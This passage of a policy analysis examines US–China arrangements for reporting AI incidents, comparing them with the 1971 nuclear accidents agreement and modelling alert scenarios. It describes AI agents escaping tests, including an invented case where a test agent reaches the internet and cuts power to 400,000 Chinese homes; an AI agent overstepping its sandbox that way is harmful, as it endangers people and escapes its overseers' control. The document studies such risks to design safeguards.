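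This threat targets a choice that a government can make, so the conditions for deterrence could hold much as they do for a planned nuclear attack. The government decides whether to build, can expect its rivals to leave it alone if it does not, and can stop. The threat is also partly deterrence by denial, because successful sabotage would keep the project from working as well as punish the state that tried it. The threat would not prevent an agent from breaking out of a test at a company whose government is keeping to the bargain.

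It might even make such accidents more dangerous. In early July OpenAI's own agents overloaded one of its internal services and caused an outage. If states had expected sabotage, officials would have had to ask whether a rival was responsible, and might have struck back before engineers found the real cause. States would also have more reason to hide their AI projects and anything that went wrong in them. Hatz cites another paper, by Baum and others (2022), that takes nearly the opposite approach. It suggests that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. Before retaliating, a government would still need to know whether an attack had taken place.

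## Agreements to report AI incidents between states

A government that finds a foreign AI agent in its networks may be unable to tell whether another state sent it. The 1971 agreement let the United States and the Soviet Union ask each other that kind of question about nuclear incidents. In September 2026 the United States and China promised to set up a channel for AI incidents, but the public commitment is a single sentence in each government's statement.

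### The September agreement

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20 and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. The system would cover incidents that count as national security threats, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). This was at least the beginning of a threshold for reporting, but neither government included that threshold in its published statement.

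On the night of September 25, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended, the White House announced in a fact sheet that the two countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council published almost the same sentence the next day, with "AI" in place of "SI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. According to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese statement and *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua, used "artificial intelligence". The difference is probably harmless unless somebody takes "super intelligence" literally, in which case the channel would cover only systems far more capable than people.

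The governments also announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Officials had just held a first round, as Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China promised it "in November 2026".

China's one-page statement gave few details, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). It also mentioned a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. An AI agent loose in a military network could fall under either the AI safety arrangement or the memorandum, and officials would need to know which one to use.

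Bessent gave the fullest account on November 10, in a speech in New York. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and expected the governments to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command. He also said the governments had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the arrangement includes no commitment to slow AI development.

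Neither government wants the channel to expand on the other's terms. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A reporter asked China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, whether China had given up its broader approach for the narrower American one. Guo answered that the United Nations should remain the main forum for governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, Sputnik reported.

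### Did the November talks take place?

The public record does not show whether the U.S.-China AI talks due in November took place. As of November 17, the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent had said this meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may regard it as the promised exchange.

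Trump told NBC afterward that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations meant to control AI.

Bessent described a more specific result, telling CNBC on November 20 that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the two governments wrote this down, it would be a prohibition that an AI system could break without anyone's orders. They would have to define "major" and "involved", and the prohibition would not cover a civilian agent that escapes from a test.

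Bessent did not mention a separate session of the AI dialogue. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced that a new US–China trade board had held its first meeting by video on November 13 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). This difference is only weak evidence that the dialogue did not meet, because governments often publicize security talks less than trade talks. The leaders are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

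### What the channel still lacks

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that nobody knew which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not disclosed who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent wanted swift notification, which does not specify a deadline.

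According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one country could still misread a technical event as an attack without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. This seems right. A duty officer who receives the words "serious AI incident" needs to know whether to alert a minister, call a power company or wait for a second message.

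Governments may also disagree about which of them should report an incident. Bessent spoke of each government giving notice of incidents that involve its own models. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model, a criminal in a third country downloads it, and an agent built on it attacks an American hospital. China may hold the criminal responsible, while the United States may call it a Chinese incident. Bessent has already complained about "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, so this disagreement could come up early.

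Two months is not a long time to leave such questions open. The hotline was a simpler device, and in 1963 it took more than four months to begin operating after the Soviet Union accepted it, though its users at least knew that it connected two leaders.

### Comparison with the 1971 treaty

The published US–China position has counterparts to some of the 1971 provisions:

| 1971 agreement | US–China position on AI, November 2026 | Counterpart |
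|---|---|---|
| Each side maintains and improves its own safeguards | Plans to compare testing practices, and undefined "minimum guardrails" | Partial |
| Immediate notice of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident | Swift notice of a serious incident involving a side's own models | Yes, but without a threshold |
| The owner tries to make the weapon harmless | – | None |
| Notice of unidentified objects or interference with warning systems | – | None |
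| Advance notice of certain missile launches | – | None |
| The hotline as the main channel for urgent messages | A new bilateral channel | Yes, on paper |

The 1971 treaty hardly constrained anyone on domestic safeguards, so the AI arrangement is not as far behind in this area as it looks. Comparing test methods might achieve more, if the experts share anything useful. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow quoted by EconoTimes, thought cooperation could begin with non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could get in the way.

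The missing duty to make the weapon harmless matters more. A developer can usually stop its own agent partway, so a promise to do so on request would be more useful than it was for missiles and would place very little burden on the developer. Stopping an agent would need some care, because one halfway through operating a power station's switches might do more damage if stopped abruptly than if somebody first worked out what it was doing. The promise also would not help with copies of a published model on other people's machines.

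The most serious gap is notice of ambiguous signals, sent by the alarmed country to the one that may be able to explain them. Bessent describes notice going the other way, from the model's owner to everyone else. But with AI the victim may well detect the problem first, as Hugging Face did in July, while the owner is still unaware of it. Even between two governments, a channel used only for owners' reports would have carried nothing for the first five days of that incident. Under the September statements, a victim could use the channel to ask a question, but the other side would not have to answer.

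Advance notice of missile launches is harder to copy for AI. Other countries' satellites can see a launch, so announcing it reveals little that they would not soon learn, and it prevents a dangerous surprise. Outsiders cannot see a hacking test unless it goes wrong, so announcing one would tell a rival which abilities a company was worried about. There would also be thousands of announcements. A more practical version would have each developer register the network addresses used in its riskiest tests with its own government, which could check those records when a foreign government asked about an intruder.

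### Proposals to fill the gaps

A proposal published in April 2026 would have states agree on escalation thresholds for an international response to AI incidents. These thresholds are hard to set. If governments had to report every break-in by an AI agent, officials would soon treat the reports as noise. Even if safeguards cut the rate in Anthropic's hacking tests by a factor of 100, a billion such tests a year would produce more than one report a day. If governments had to report only incidents that might lead to war, as under the 1971 agreement, the channel might stay unused for years, and nobody could be sure that it worked.

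The United States and the Soviet Union eventually dealt with this by using the hotline for emergencies and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for routine notices. An AI arrangement could also have separate channels for urgent and routine reports. Urgent alerts might cover agents that affect power, hospitals, military networks or missile warning, especially if the agent is still running or the victim can't tell who sent it. Technical staff could periodically exchange reports of lesser break-ins.

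Routine messages also prepare staff for an emergency. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments should practise talking before a crisis. Staff who already exchange dull messages every week will notice an unusual one and will know who is at the other end. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy work with the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit that is also trying to build CATALINK, a crisis communications system that would keep working during a conflict. Such a system could matter for AI incidents too, since an agent that disrupts networks might disrupt the line officials would use to discuss it.

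RAND's 2025 report on preparing for a loss of control over AI deals with the earlier steps of detecting that a system is out of control, raising the alarm and containing it. Developers and governments should rehearse these steps before they need them. An international channel depends on them, because a government can't pass on an alert it never received from its own companies, and it can't reliably keep a promise to stop an agent if nobody knows who has the authority to stop it.

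Another proposal is for a reporting system between the United States and China in which reports would be voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. The 1971 treaty also rightly omitted penalties. Confidentiality should also encourage reports, because a government could admit a failure without publicly revealing which of its models can break into a power grid. But an agent that has entered one country's systems may also be in other countries' systems. Those countries would be exposed if the United States and China kept reports completely secret, so the two governments would need a way to warn them without describing the incident in full.

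Voluntary reporting is the weakest part of these agreements, because a state has little reason to report an intrusion that the victim has not found. A sensible compromise would require reports of the few kinds of incident that could frighten a government into acting, and leave the rest voluntary. The requirement would still be hard to enforce, although a company's records might later show what its government knew.

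Britain wants to bring in more countries. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on November 30, 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. A compact among 20 or so governments could help with incidents like the Medicare break-in, which would never have been reported through a US–China channel.

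Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and China prefers the United Nations, so the plan would be hard to carry out. Incident disclosure may be the easiest part of the compact to save, since both countries have already accepted the principle between themselves. Independent checks would be much harder to save, because outsiders would have to examine American and Chinese companies.

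### A hypothetical blackout

The following case is invented. An American company is testing whether its agent can take over a simulated power grid. A configuration error gives the agent access to the internet. It finds a power company in a Chinese province, mistakes it for part of the simulation, and opens switches at several substations. About 400,000 homes lose power. The American and Chinese navies happen to be holding exercises near each other that week.

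| Hours after the blackout | China, without a channel | United States, without a channel | With a working channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Knows that switches have opened. Suspects a fault. | Knows nothing. | No difference yet. |
| 4 | Finds that the commands came through rented servers in the United States. | Knows nothing. The company's software has raised an alert that nobody has read. | China sends the time of the blackout and the server addresses, and asks for an explanation. |
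| 8 | Fears a wider attack. Disconnects other utilities and puts military cyber units on alert. | Sees the Chinese alert but not the reason for it. | The company matches the addresses to its test. Engineers on both sides agree on how to stop the agent safely. |
| 24 | Concludes that only a capable state could have done this. | Learns from the company that its agent was responsible, or is still waiting while the company takes legal advice. | China is checking the agent's records against its own. |

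Without a reporting channel, the danger is probably greatest around the eighth hour. China's precautions are reasonable, but American officers who don't know about the blackout could mistake them for preparations for an attack. If those officers raise their own alert level, which would also be reasonable, China will have a second piece of evidence that the blackout was the start of an attack.

With a channel, Washington would have known by the fourth hour why Beijing was nervous, even before anyone had found the agent, and could have avoided actions that would make matters worse. The channel would not have restored the power any faster in the first few hours.

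All this depends on China being willing to ask. If Chinese officials suspect an American attack, asking Washington would reveal that they have found the intruder, and perhaps how. They can reveal less by sending only what the intruder must already know, such as the time of the blackout and the servers it used. They might still prefer to watch the intruder quietly for a day. The 1971 treaty tried to overcome the same reluctance by requiring its parties to ask.

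If grid operators can close the switches by hand and restore power by morning, China loses little by waiting for an answer. Manual controls at a power station therefore give leaders time, as survivable forces did in the Cold War.

### When the report is missing or false

An obvious objection is that the government responsible for reporting may not know that anything has happened. An AI company has to notice the incident and tell its government, and the government has to tell the victim. Suppose that the chance of the company noticing within a day is 30 percent, that it then tells its government half the time, and that the government passes the news on 80 percent of the time. The victim would get a warning within a day in only 12 percent of cases:

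0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12

Now suppose that the victim asks first and supplies technical details. The company knows what to look for, so it finds the incident within a day 60 percent of the time, and it is harder to ignore a direct question from its own government, so it answers 90 percent of the time. The figure rises to about 43 percent:

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.432

These inputs are guesses. If they are roughly right, letting victims ask questions could be more useful than demanding faster confessions, but even with a good system the victim would often hear nothing useful for a day.

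A company may know about an incident and not report it. It might fear lawsuits, fines or the loss of a government contract, or reasonably want to be sure of the facts first. A treaty between governments cannot by itself prevent delays like OpenAI's in the Medicare case, because the company is not a party to it. Each government would have to require its developers to report serious incidents, within hours for the worst, and give them a monitored address for reports. A government can penalize companies for concealing incidents even if the arrangement between states is non-punitive, as long as companies do not expect a worse penalty for reporting them.

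The remaining objection is that an attacker could falsely claim that an attack was an accident. This lie is more tempting with AI because stray agents are more common than stray missiles. Suppose that after a blackout the victim thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other government ordered it. Suppose also that half of attackers would send a message blaming an accident, while only 60 percent of innocent governments would send one in time, because the rest would not yet know about the accident. Of the governments that send a message, 80 percent of the innocent ones and 10 percent of the attackers could supply records that convince the victim's engineers.

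| What the victim receives | Chance that the other government ordered it |
|---|---|
| No message | 35% |
| A message blaming an accident | 26% |
| A message with convincing records | 4% |
| A message without convincing records | 62% |

On these figures, the message alone is weak evidence, and so is silence, so a state should not assume that a government is guilty because it is slow to respond. Most of the information is in the records of what the company told the agent to do, what the agent did, and what it wrote while working. A state could forge these records, but they would have to match the logs on the victim's own computers, and the forger would not know exactly what those logs contained.

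An innocent government might still refuse to hand over records because they would reveal a great deal about an advanced model, and on these figures its refusal would make it look guilty. The two sides could reduce that risk by agreeing beforehand on a short list of what to share, perhaps the agent's instructions and its commands on the victim's network but not the model or its training. They could also let a small group of technical staff from both countries read the rest without taking copies. The governments have not said whether they will share anything beyond statements through the new channel.
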